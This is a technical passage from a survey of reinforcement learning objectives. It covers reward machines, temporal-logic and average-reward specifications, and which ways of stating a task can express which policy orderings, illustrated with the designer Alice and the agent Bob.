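This is more convenient but adds no expressive power, because Alice could name each formula and use the names as labels in an ordinary reward machine. As expected, the symbolic version of QRM produced exactly the same results as the original when both started from the same random seed. An agent that had no machine but saw the last 100 states did much worse, although 100 states should have covered every step of the task. Such formulas are practical if the state is a short list of meaningful numbers,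 but it would be very hard to write one that detects a coffee cup in the pixels of an image.

According to Krug and Neider, the conditions in first-order reward machines can refer to properties of objects and to whole sets of objects, so Alice could write "every red box" instead of listing the boxes. This often reduces the number of machine states and speeds up learning. The machines still need a labelling function, and Krug and Neider tested them only in small, discrete environments.

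Adalat and Belardinelli's reward monitors give partial credit by using labels that can take any value from 0 to 1. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts. A monitor can also block all further reward once the agent violates a safety condition.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and the environments' usual hand-written rewards in 12 environments. These are some of the average task-completion scores, in percent:

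| Environment | Hand-written | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

Graded monitors beat true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments but did worse than hand-written rewards in nine. Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's claim that graded monitors consistently match or outperform true-or-false ones. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that a grade can mislead. In a grid world, for example, the distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so Bob may spend time exploring cells that are close to the goal but don't lead there.

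### Inferring a machine from behavior

If Alice can't write the machine down, Bob can infer one from the rewards he observes. Krug and Neider's algorithm starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm saves the run and finds the smallest machine that fits all the saved runs. In a grid of offices, the inferred machine gave the right reward on every possible run. In a continuous version, the machine was slightly wrong because the edges of a room were off by up to about 0.002, but Bob still learned a good policy.

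In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a machine without seeing any rewards. They assume that an expert acts optimally for a reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that the observer knows the expert's action probabilities after every sequence of labels up to some length. If these probabilities differ in the same cell after two label sequences, the sequences must lead to different machine states. A solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies these constraints, and inverse reinforcement learning then infers the rewards.

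Shehab and colleagues prove that label sequences longer than |S|u² provide no new information, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. If two candidate machines run side by side on the same labels, there are at most |S|u² combinations of an environment state and the two machine states, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Removing the labels between the repeats gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination.

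Much shorter sequences can be enough in practice. In a task of patrolling four rooms in order, with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256, but sequences of length 6 were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its states.

A block-stacking task was more ambiguous. The robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. The true machine has four states, but more than 1,000 four-state machines fit the expert's behavior, and so did a three-state machine. Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random in both cases and an observer can't tell from its behavior which one happened.

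The guarantee also covers only the environment where the expert acted, just as an ordinary reward that Bob infers in one environment may fail in another. Shehab and colleagues leave to future work the question of how many demonstrations it takes to estimate the action probabilities well enough.

### Generating a machine from language and images

Alice could also describe the task in words. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) have a language model write both the list of labels and the reward machine. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then decides which labels are true in each image. Over 12 tasks with ten attempts each, 114 of the 120 generated machines were equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the language model received the expert's list of labels, all 120 machines were correct.

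The paper's learning experiments used expert-written machines and labels, so they don't test the whole process from description to behavior. But they do show that a machine makes the vision-language model's task easier. A robot that had to put a cube in a drawer succeeded 87% of the time with the reward machine and at most 6% of the time with the three methods that didn't use one. Two of those methods used the model to judge progress or success on the whole task.

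Wrong labels can still cause trouble. If the model mistakenly reports "coffee", the office machine moves to u₁, and Bob earns a reward for arriving empty-handed. Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed unreliable labels as an open problem. Parac and colleagues' solution is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that the labels are right, and to give this list of probabilities to Bob as part of his state. The table shows success rates on four robot tasks:

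| Task | Trusting every label | Tracking probabilities | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Close and lock the drawer and window | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Tracking probabilities made up for nearly all the labelling errors in the first three tasks, but not in the last, which depends on the two labels the model got wrong most often, a closed drawer and a closed window. The method also needs to know how often each label is wrong, so someone still has to provide correct labels for a small set of runs.

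## Tasks about infinite runs: temporal logic and average reward

Some tasks have no last step. A guard robot may have to stay inside a building forever, or keep visiting two rooms for as long as it runs. Alice can state such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave as intended. Formulas combine facts about a single step, such as "inside" or "at the goal", using "and", "or", "not" and four operators:

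- "next f" means that f is true at the next step;
- "f until g" means that g is true now or at some later step, and f is true at every step before that;
- "eventually f" means that f is true now or at some later step;
- "always f" means that f is true now and at every later step.

Alice can also nest the operators. "Always eventually A" means that no matter how much time has passed, Bob will visit A again, so he visits it infinitely often.

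| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay safe forever | always inside |
| Reach a goal | eventually goal |
| Keep visiting two rooms | (always eventually A) and (always eventually B) |

An infinite run either satisfies a temporal logic formula or violates it. The operators in these formulas never expire, unlike those of GLTL. A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, so each formula orders all policies, including stochastic ones.

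### A probability that jumps

Suppose Bob starts inside a building and can stay or leave at every step, but can't come back. Let π_α be the policy that leaves with probability α at each step. Bob is still inside after t steps with probability (1 − α)ᵗ, which shrinks to 0 as t grows unless α is 0. The formula "always inside" therefore gives π₀ a score of 1 and every other π_α a score of 0.

Subramani and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.5 that no discounted reward reproduces this ordering, even with a reward machine. For example, let Bob earn 1 for every step he begins inside, with γ = 0.9. The value of π_α is then 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)):

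| α | Probability of never leaving | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values fall gradually, while the probability drops from 1 to 0 at once. To see that other rewards can't do better, suppose that every reward lies between −c and c and may depend on the whole history. By the end of step t, π_α has chosen to leave with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹. If it hasn't, its history is the same as that of π₀, and so is its reward. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 2c times that probability. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

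|V(π_α) − V(π₀)| ≤ 2cα / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]

The right side goes to 0 as α does. If all the policies with α > 0 had the same value v, as Alice's ordering requires, then π₀ would also have value v and could not rank above them.

How much this matters for a single task like this is debatable. The reward in the table puts π₀ first. It also ranks a policy that stays for an average of 1,000 steps above one that leaves at once, whereas the formula treats them as equally bad. If training may stop before Bob's policy is perfect, the reward's ordering is arguably more useful.

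Alice could reproduce the formula's ordering exactly with a penalty of 1 for leaving and a discount of 1 while Bob is inside, which would give π₀ a value of 0 and the rest a value of −1. But White's transition-dependent discounts exclude this case, because an agent that stays forever never makes a transition with a discount below 1.

### Translating a formula without knowing the probabilities

Alice might not mind how a reward ranks imperfect policies if she knew that the best policy for the reward was also the best for the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a translation can guarantee this. The translation may use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the resulting reward must maximize the probability of satisfying the formula,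 whatever the transition probabilities are.

They prove in Theorem 1 that no translation to discounted rewards does this for "eventually goal", even if the rewards can depend on the whole history. The proof also adapts to "always safe".

In a version of their example, Bob can take a shortcut, which either gets him to the goal at once or leaves him stuck forever. He can instead join a queue, where each step gets him to the goal with probability q. If q is positive, queuing eventually succeeds with probability 1, though it may take many steps.

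Suppose the shortcut works with probability 0.95 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The value of the shortcut is 0.95, and that of the queue is γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)). Queuing has the higher value only if γ exceeds 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05q). This threshold is about 0.9995 for q = 0.01 and 0.99995 for q = 0.001, so no fixed γ is high enough for every q.

Changing the reward doesn't help. If q is 0 and the shortcut always works, the reward must give the shortcut a strictly higher value. If the shortcut instead fails very rarely and q is very slightly positive, the discounted values hardly change, so the shortcut still has the higher value even though only the queue now succeeds with probability 1.

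If Alice knew the probabilities, she could compute the best policy herself and penalize every departure from it. The theorem rules out a translation that would let her skip computing that policy.

### Modelling errors and finite samples

The same jumps make temporal formulas sensitive to small errors in a model of the environment. Suppose Bob can stand still, which is safe, or try to leap across a gap, which always ends in a fall. Alice's simulator gets these probabilities wrong by 0.001, so in it Bob falls with probability 0.001 per step while standing still, and his leap succeeds with probability 0.001, after which he is safe forever.

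In the simulator, an agent that stands still is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy for "always safe" is to jump immediately. In reality, jumping always fails and standing still is always safe. Alur and colleagues use a similar environment to show that even the smallest error can turn the best policy into the worst. A discounted reward of 1 for each safe step, with γ = 0.9, avoids this mistake because standing still has a value of 9.91 in the simulator and jumping has a value of about 1.01.

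Alice could try changing the environment as well as the reward, for example by adding memory or ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues allow this as long as Bob can simulate the new environment from samples of the old one. They call such a reduction robust if every policy whose reward is close enough to the best also satisfies the formula with close to the best probability. They prove in Theorem 8 that "always safe" has no robust reduction to discounted reward if each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the original.

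Learning directly from the formula, without any reward, has limits too. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples fixed in advance if and only if the formula is *finitary*. The number of samples may depend on the formula, the size of the environment and the accuracy Alice wants, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 30 steps" is finitary, but none of the three tasks in the first table are.

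Their argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Bob has two buttons. One takes him to the goal with probability p per press, and the other drops him into a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Until he has seen one of these events, he can only guess which button is which. After N presses, he has seen nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two environments. To keep his chance of error below δ, he needs

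N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that means at least 161 presses if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be even smaller, no number of presses is enough for every environment. In experiments with existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety and reachability.

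Alice can restore the guarantee by adding a deadline, which makes the formula finitary, or by supplying a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that works within a time budget and reports how far its policy might be from the best, but the reported error can be as large as 1, in which case it is useless to her.

### Rewarding an automaton's accepting steps

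Most practical methods translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton for infinite runs. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run that passes through them infinitely often. For the two rooms, the automaton needs two states, "looking for A" and "looking for B". It makes the accepting transition when Bob finds B and completes a round. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but these automata recognize a larger class of properties than LTL can express, called ω-regular.

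Some formulas require the automaton to guess. For example, "eventually always inside" lets Bob go out for a while but requires him to come in for good at some point, and the run so far can't show whether he already has. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses automata in which all guessing happens before the accepting part begins, and Bob makes the guess himself as an extra action. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a broader class for continuing tasks, "good-for-MDP" automata, which let Bob guess as he goes without lowering his best chance of success.

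The obvious reward, a fixed amount for each accepting step, favors frequent accepting steps over the certainty of continuing to make them. Hahn and colleagues compare a steady policy, which is sure to make an accepting step every ten steps, with a gamble that has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and otherwise never makes any. The steady policy is more likely to satisfy the formula, but the gamble collects more reward on average.

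Their solution is to end the run with a small probability at each accepting step and count that ending as success. The run is certain to end this way if the agent keeps making accepting steps, however far apart they are, but probably won't if the agent makes only a few.

Alur and colleagues summarize the guarantee that, if the ending probability is small enough, the best policy for this new task is also the best for the formula. But how small it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose a third policy has a 0.001 risk of a permanent breakdown after each accepting step, so it is certain to violate the formula. With an ending probability of 0.01, it still succeeds at the new task about 91% of the time and ranks above the gamble. Alice has to reduce the ending probability below about 0.001 to rank it below the gamble.

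Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out another difficulty. Without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck on wrong values. If it starts by assuming that every state has a value of 1, for example, it may never lower any of them. They use two discounts instead. An accepting state has a discount γ_B and earns 1 − γ_B, while every other state earns nothing and has a discount γ much closer to 1. The table compares the methods, with the steady policy starting at an accepting step:

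| Score | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward of 0.01 per accepting step, constant discount of 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Ending runs at random | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

Raising the constant discount and scaling the reward to match would leave the steady policy's value at about 0.1. With two discounts, a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ goes to 1, provided that 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy once γ is above a threshold, which again depends on the transition probabilities. In the queue example, the threshold is the same 0.9995 or 0.99995 as before.

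Later schemes change which steps are discounted. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) describes *eventual discounting*, which applies the discount only at steps with a positive reward. Waiting then doesn't lower the return, so the queue beats the shortcut for every positive q. But with suitable scaling, n accepting steps give a return of 1 − γⁿ. This is also the probability that a run with n accepting steps ends in success under Hahn and colleagues' method, if each accepting step ends the run with probability 1 − γ. The policy that risks a breakdown therefore causes the same problem.

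*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) makes the rewards more frequent. Its automaton records which parts of a repeating task Bob has done recently, so he can earn one reward for room A and another for room B instead of one per round. This method also finds an optimal policy if the discount is close enough to 1.

Another option is to change the logic, as *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) does by giving the temporal operators discount factors. It uses the same factor for all of them to avoid policies that need infinite memory. Alice no longer has to worry about how well a reward approximates the original formula, but the discounted formula defines a different task.

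### Long-run average reward

Alice can also drop discounting and score a policy by its limit-average reward, the expected reward per step as the length of the run goes to infinity. Like the formula's probability, this score can jump when the policy changes slightly. In the building example, a reward of 1 for each step inside gives π₀ an average of 1 and every other π_α an average of 0.

Alur and colleagues prove that limit-average reward machines can express both safety and reachability without knowledge of the probabilities. For "eventually goal", the machine gives a reward of 0 until Bob reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterward. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "always safe", the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterward.

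By Theorem 3, however, no machine that reads only the labels can do the same for repeated visits ("always eventually A") in every environment. If A comes up rarely enough, the average reward is almost the same as if it never came up. A policy whose visits are frequent but might never start then gets a higher average than one whose visits are rare but certain, as in the comparison between the gamble and the steady policy.

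Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also takes states and actions as input could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every ω-regular task. The machine rewards Bob for following a plan instead of for each visit. In parts of the expanded process where Bob can satisfy the formula forever, the machine assigns one action to each state, and he satisfies the formula forever by following these actions. He earns 1 per step while he follows them and 0 after he deviates, so his average for following them is 1 whether a round takes two steps or a hundred.

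Because Alice doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records the ones Bob has seen and updates the plan when he discovers a new one. This record can make the machine exponentially large. If she knows which transitions are possible, even if she doesn't know their probabilities, the machine can be about as small as the formula's automaton.

The machine's memory is essential. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit it stays at home forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for staying at home. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no Markov reward on the original states can make only the right policies optimal.

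The paper answers another of Alur and colleagues' open questions by giving a method that learns optimal policies in the limit. Many earlier methods for average reward assumed, for example, that Bob could get from any state to any other. That assumption fails here, because a car that has visited the station twice can't return to a state where it has visited only once. The new method solves a series of discounted problems on the expanded process. In round k, the discount is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted chance of failure is 1/k². The chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. A deterministic policy with a lower long-run average falls behind by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to k, so it eventually falls outside the permitted error.

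The lemma behind this result needs a correction because it fails for some stochastic policies. In the building, a policy that leaves with probability 1/k³ per step is within 1/k of the best discounted value in round k, but its long-run average is 0 in every round. The argument works if the discounted algorithm returns only deterministic policies. Even then, Bob can't tell when he has reached the round after which every returned policy is optimal, and no bound on that round holds for all transition probabilities.

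## How the ways of stating an objective compare

A temporal formula or a long-run average can rank "never leave the building" first and treat every policy that might leave as equally bad. No discounted reward can do both. But these alternatives can't do everything a Markov reward does. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, which they call formalisms, and found that each of the practical ones fails on some task that another can handle.

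The paper counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of the stationary policies that the other can. Each ordering includes stochastic policies and ranks every pair of policies, with ties allowed. A single counterexample, meaning one ordering in one environment, is enough to disprove such a claim, but proving it requires a construction that works in every finite environment. The paper proves whether the relation holds for all 289 ordered pairs of its 17 formalisms, including each formalism paired with itself.

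Three groups each contain three equally expressive formalisms, which leaves 11 distinct levels of expressiveness. The table shows all but one, a direct ranking of all policies, which can express everything by definition.

| Objective | An ordering it can produce | An ordering it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | three actions in order of preference | XOR |
| Reward machine | XOR | "never leave" first, with all policies that might leave tied |
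| Long-run average reward | "never leave" first, with all policies that might leave tied | one of two routes to the same final state above the other |
| Temporal logic | XOR | three actions in order of preference |
| Markov reward plus a term for randomness | "always a₁" and "always a₂" tied, above any mix | XOR |
| Function of the expected return, f(E[G]) | success at least half the time above anything less | using all three actions above leaving one out |
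| Expected value of a function of the trajectory | anything the first four objectives can | success at least half the time above anything less |
| Function of the occupancy measure | anything the objectives above can | lexicographic priorities |
| Ordering of occupancy measures | lexicographic priorities | preferences about states Bob never reaches |
| Function of the policy | preferences about states Bob never reaches | lexicographic priorities |

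### Orderings that separate them

Suppose there is one state and Alice ranks "always a₁" first, "always a₂" second and "always a₃" third. Markov rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for a₁, a₂ and a₃ express this ranking. A temporal formula can't, because each of these policies produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or violates it. With only two possible scores, at least two of the three policies tie. This limitation disappears once chance is involved. For example, the formula "the first action is a₁" ranks stochastic policies by their probability of starting with a₁.

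Average reward ignores anything that happens only at the start, as in the petrol station example, so it ranks two routes to the same final state equally. Sometimes this is what Alice wants. Suppose Bob starts at a depot or a building site with equal probability. Two routes lead from the depot to the site, one cheap and one expensive, and at the site he can stay or go back. Alice most wants him to stay. If he does, he uses a route at most once, and she doesn't care which. If he shuttles back and forth forever, she prefers the cheap route.

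Average reward can express this with a reward of 2 for staying, 1 for the cheap route and 0 otherwise. A discounted Markov reward has to be the same for both routes to produce the tie, so it can't favor the cheap one. So neither formalism can express everything the other can, although Abel and Ho list average reward as the more expressive of the two.

Regularized reinforcement learning adds a term to the reward that depends on Bob's action probabilities in the current state. A penalty for randomness can rank "always a₁" and "always a₂" equally and above any mix of the two. No function of trajectories can do that, because the value of a mix lies between the values of the policies it combines. But for deterministic policies the term is a fixed amount for each action, which Alice could have included in the reward, so regularization still can't express XOR.

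A function of the expected return, f(E[G]), can express XOR. In the alternating example with γ = 1/2, let the rewards for a₁ and a₂ be −1 and 1 in s₀, and 2 and −2 in s₁. The expected returns are −8/3 for π₁₂, 8/3 for π₂₁ and 0 for π₁₁ and π₂₂, so taking the absolute value ranks the two acceptable policies above the two bad ones. An agent that tosses a coin at every step also gets 0, the same value as the bad policies.

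The same formalism can express a probability threshold. If success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0, Alice can set f to 1 when the expected return is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. All policies that succeed at least half the time then tie. A function of trajectories can't produce this tie, for the same reason that a history-dependent reward couldn't express the threshold for delivering parcels.

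However, f depends on only one number. Suppose Alice wants Bob to use all three actions in the one-state environment, and the actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Always taking the middle action gives an average reward of 1 per step, and so does choosing among all three with equal probability, so f gives both policies the same score. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because either one of the three lies between the other two or two of them are equal. A reward machine can solve this because it tracks which actions Bob has tried and can reward him once he has tried them all.

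### Priorities that no number can represent

No function from policies to numbers can express lexicographic priorities. Let p be the probability that Bob takes a₁ in s₀, and q the probability that he takes it in s₁. Alice wants p as high as possible and uses q only to break ties. Suppose some score f(p, q) reproduced her ranking.

1. For each p, f(p, 1) must be higher than f(p, 0), so the two scores mark the ends of an interval.
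2. If p′ is larger than p, every score for p′ must be higher than every score for p. The intervals for different values of p therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each p would have a fraction of its own.

Fractions can be arranged in a list, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't, so there aren't enough fractions and no such score exists.

The proof works only if the probabilities can take a continuum of values. If Bob's probabilities were all multiples of 0.001, the weighted sum 1,001p + q would rank every policy correctly. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the practical difficulty there is that the weights become enormous.

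### What the equivalences cost

The expected value of f(G), where f can be any function of a single discounted return G, is as expressive as the expected value of any function of the whole trajectory. If the possible transitions are numbered from 0 to at most 8, each transition's reward is its number, and γ = 0.1, then the digits of the return record the transitions in order. For example, a run through transitions 3, 0, 2 and 5 has a return that begins 3.025. The function f can therefore recover the trajectory from the return and assign it any score Alice likes.

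The general construction requires γ to be below 1/(|S||A||S|), where |S||A||S| is the number of combinations of a state, an action and a next state. In a 25-cell grid with four actions, that means γ below 1/2,500. An ordinary 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, which is too few to record five steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on infinite precision and arbitrarily complicated functions, and suggest repeating the comparison with restrictions such as requiring f to be continuous. With a continuous f, E[f(G)] could still express everything a reward machine can, but not the "never leave" ordering, because small changes to a policy would make only small changes to its score.

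A second equivalence is that functions of several expected returns, such as min(J₁, J₂), can express as much as functions of the occupancy measure, given enough reward functions. If each combination of state, action and next state has its own reward function, which gives 1 for that transition and 0 for all others, the expected returns are the entries of the occupancy measure. For stationary policies, the occupancy measure also determines the probability of every run, so functions of those probabilities are equally expressive. The third equivalence is the same result for orderings instead of functions.

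This takes at most |S||A| reward functions, because the environment fixes how often each action leads to each next state. Subramani and colleagues write that it requires more, |S||A||S|, or 2,500 in the grid. The minimum is the dimension of the set of occupancy measures, which is |S|(|A| − 1) if Bob can reach every state. Even in this small grid, that is 75 reward functions, far more than a designer would write by hand.

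### What the comparison leaves out

The results cover only stationary policies. If a formalism cannot produce an ordering of stationary policies, it still cannot do so when policies can use memory, but some of the positive results fail. In the one-state example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has the same occupancy measure as one that tosses it once and repeats the result forever, but a reward machine that rewards each change of action gives them different values. Reward machines, which are near the bottom of the comparison for stationary policies, can therefore express an objective that no function or ordering of occupancy measures can.

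Memory can also greatly affect an agent's performance. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which only the best of k attempts counts. It proves that agents that remember earlier attempts can outperform agents without memory by a constant factor, even if the agents without memory can use a different policy for each attempt. The agent needs only the current state, the best result so far and the return so far in the current attempt, not the full history.

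The comparison also assumes a constant discount. Markov rewards with transition-dependent discounts would rank strictly above ordinary Markov rewards, since they can produce more orderings in the alternating example. They would rank no higher than functions of trajectories, because their return is itself a function of the trajectory.

Subramani and colleagues also do not study how hard each objective is to optimize, though they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. An arbitrary function of trajectories could give a reward of 1 for one particular sequence of 30 moves and 0 for everything else. With four possible moves per step, Bob would have more than 10¹⁸ sequences to search and nothing to guide the search. Researchers therefore work with functions that have some structure. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification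 Objectives* (2026), for example, the reward for a whole run might be the number of times it satisfies a formula. Abel and Ho list goal languages and whether dynamic programming works for each, but the list is a rough guide, and its entry for "satisficing", or settling for good enough, is "unknown".

### Whether Alice should want the extra objectives

Subramani and colleagues ask whether much is gained by going beyond functions of trajectories. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, and Alice judges policies by the trajectories they produce, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that a function of trajectories can express any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. All 17 formalisms produce complete and transitive rankings, so any of these rankings that a function of trajectories can't express must violate independence or continuity.

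Many tasks that Markov rewards can't express satisfy all four axioms, so a designer who wants them isn't being irrational. A history-dependent reward can express the XOR ordering and the dishwashing task, so the only axiom they violate is temporal γ-indifference. The "never leave" ordering doesn't violate the continuity axiom, even though its score jumps, because the probability of staying inside is an expected utility.

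Penalizing variance is harder to defend. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose his score is the mean return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing 1 only after first receiving 0 always gives a return of 1, which scores 1. To maximize his score, Bob must therefore turn down the second reward whenever he received the first, even though this lowers his return from 2 to 1.

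Bowling and colleagues attribute this example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and say that expanding the state fixes it. A reward on the expanded state can make Bob's strange policy optimal. But the objective also violates independence, so no such reward reproduces the objective's ranking of all stochastic policies.

The case for independence is that if Alice prefers an apple to a banana, she should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Constrained objectives break this rule. In the earlier example, Alice preferred the safe plan A to the more profitable plan B, but she preferred B when a coin toss might replace her choice with an especially safe third plan. If the toss leaves her choice in place, she will want A again. She might therefore pay a small fee to commit Bob to B before the toss and another to release him afterward.

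They also violate continuity. Suppose average safety must be at least 0, and three plans have profits of 10, 5 and 0 and safety of 0, 0 and −1. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst plans to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of the worst plan breaks the limit, and with no chance of it the mixture is simply the best plan. (Bowling and colleagues make the same point, but their example tests a mixture of the middle and worst plans.)

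The reversal is reasonable if the probabilities stand for proportions. If half of Alice's robots follow B and half follow the third plan, the fleet has an average safety of 0, and there is no later coin flip whose result could change her mind. But then the outcome she cares about is the record of the whole fleet, and her preferences over fleet records can satisfy the axioms. Those preferences may also differ from the constraint she wrote down. Suppose she needs at least 900 of 1,000 parcels to arrive on time. A policy with a success rate of exactly 0.9 misses that target nearly half the time, while one with a rate of 0.92 misses it about 1% of the time. She should prefer the second policy, but a threshold of 0.9 ranks the two equally.

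Fairness gives a better reason to reject independence. If two people need the only seat in Bob's car, Alice may prefer a coin toss to always choosing the same person, even though every run ends with one of them in the seat. A function of trajectories can't express this preference if the trajectories record only who got the seat. But if Bob tosses a real coin and the state records the result, Alice can express it by rewarding him for following the toss.

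Designers rarely want strict lexicographic priorities, because two policies almost never tie exactly on the first objective, so the second objective almost never affects the ranking. Ignoring small differences in the first objective can lead to cycles. Suppose differences below 0.01 don't count, and three policies score (1, 0), (0.992, 1) and (0.984, 2) on the two objectives. The second policy beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. None of the 17 formalisms allows such a cycle.

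None of the 17 formalisms allows gaps in a ranking either. Abel and Ho, like Bowling and colleagues, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't always be compared. If Alice has no view on how two policies compare, each formalism still ranks one above the other or treats them as tied.

Constraints have a practical advantage even for a designer whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Alice may know that at least 90% of deliveries should be on time without knowing how much fuel a late parcel is worth. A weight that produces 90% in one city might produce only 70% in another with worse traffic, whereas the constraint requires at least 90% in both.

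## When an inexpressible task is forced into a Markov reward

Markov rewards are the default in reinforcement learning, so a designer like Alice may use one without checking whether it can express her task. If Bob then behaves badly, there are three possible explanations. Alice may have chosen a poor reward when a better one was available, as with the rewards that made entering the lava better than wandering forever. She may have inferred the reward from too little data, as when Bob watched an expert in only one map. Or there may be no Markov reward on Bob's states that expresses the task. Alice can fix the first problem by choosing more carefully and the second by collecting more data, but neither will help with the third.

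### The closest reward can favor a bad policy

Suppose the two states of the alternating environment are cupboards that both hold cups and saucers. Bob takes a cup with a₁ and a saucer with a₂. Alice wants one of each, so her set of acceptable policies is π₁₂ and π₂₁, the XOR task. She scores both at 10. Two cups are still fairly useful, so π₁₁ gets 8, while π₂₂, which brings two saucers, gets 0.

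No Markov reward reproduces these scores. The values of π₁₂ and π₂₁ must have the same total as those of π₁₁ and π₂₂, but Alice's scores add up to 20 and 8. The best fit by least squares closes this gap of 12 by moving every score by 3:

| Policy | Alice's score | Best Markov fit | Best fit if Alice never scores π₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ (two cups) | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| π₁₂ (a pair) | 10 | 7 | 10 |
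| π₂₁ (a pair) | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| π₂₂ (two saucers) | 0 | 3 | 12 |

With γ = 1/2, rewards of 4.5 for a cup in s₀, 7.5 for a cup in s₁ and 1.5 for a saucer in either state produce the fitted values. Bob therefore brings two cups, which Alice counts as bad. The fit gives cups higher rewards because, for either cupboard, the policies that take a cup there score 9 on average and those that take a saucer score 5.

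If Alice never scores π₂₂, a Markov reward can fit the other three scores perfectly, but it implies a value of 12 for π₂₂, so Bob brings the two saucers she wanted least. She can correct that mistake by scoring π₂₂, but the preference for two cups remains no matter how many times she scores all four policies.

Alice could do better by giving up part of her task. A reward of 0 for a cup in s₀ and a saucer in s₁, and −1 for anything else, makes π₁₂ the only optimal policy. This reward wrongly makes π₂₁ suboptimal, but Bob still brings a matching pair. But to choose this reward, Alice has to realize that her task is inexpressible and decide which part to give up, since least squares doesn't do either for her.

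### Why reward learning inherits the problem

Many systems learn their reward from people's comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behavior and picks the one they prefer. The program assigns a reward to each step, adds up the rewards in each clip, and adjusts the rewards until the preferred clips tend to have higher totals. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers a clip with total G to one with total G′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(G′ − G)).

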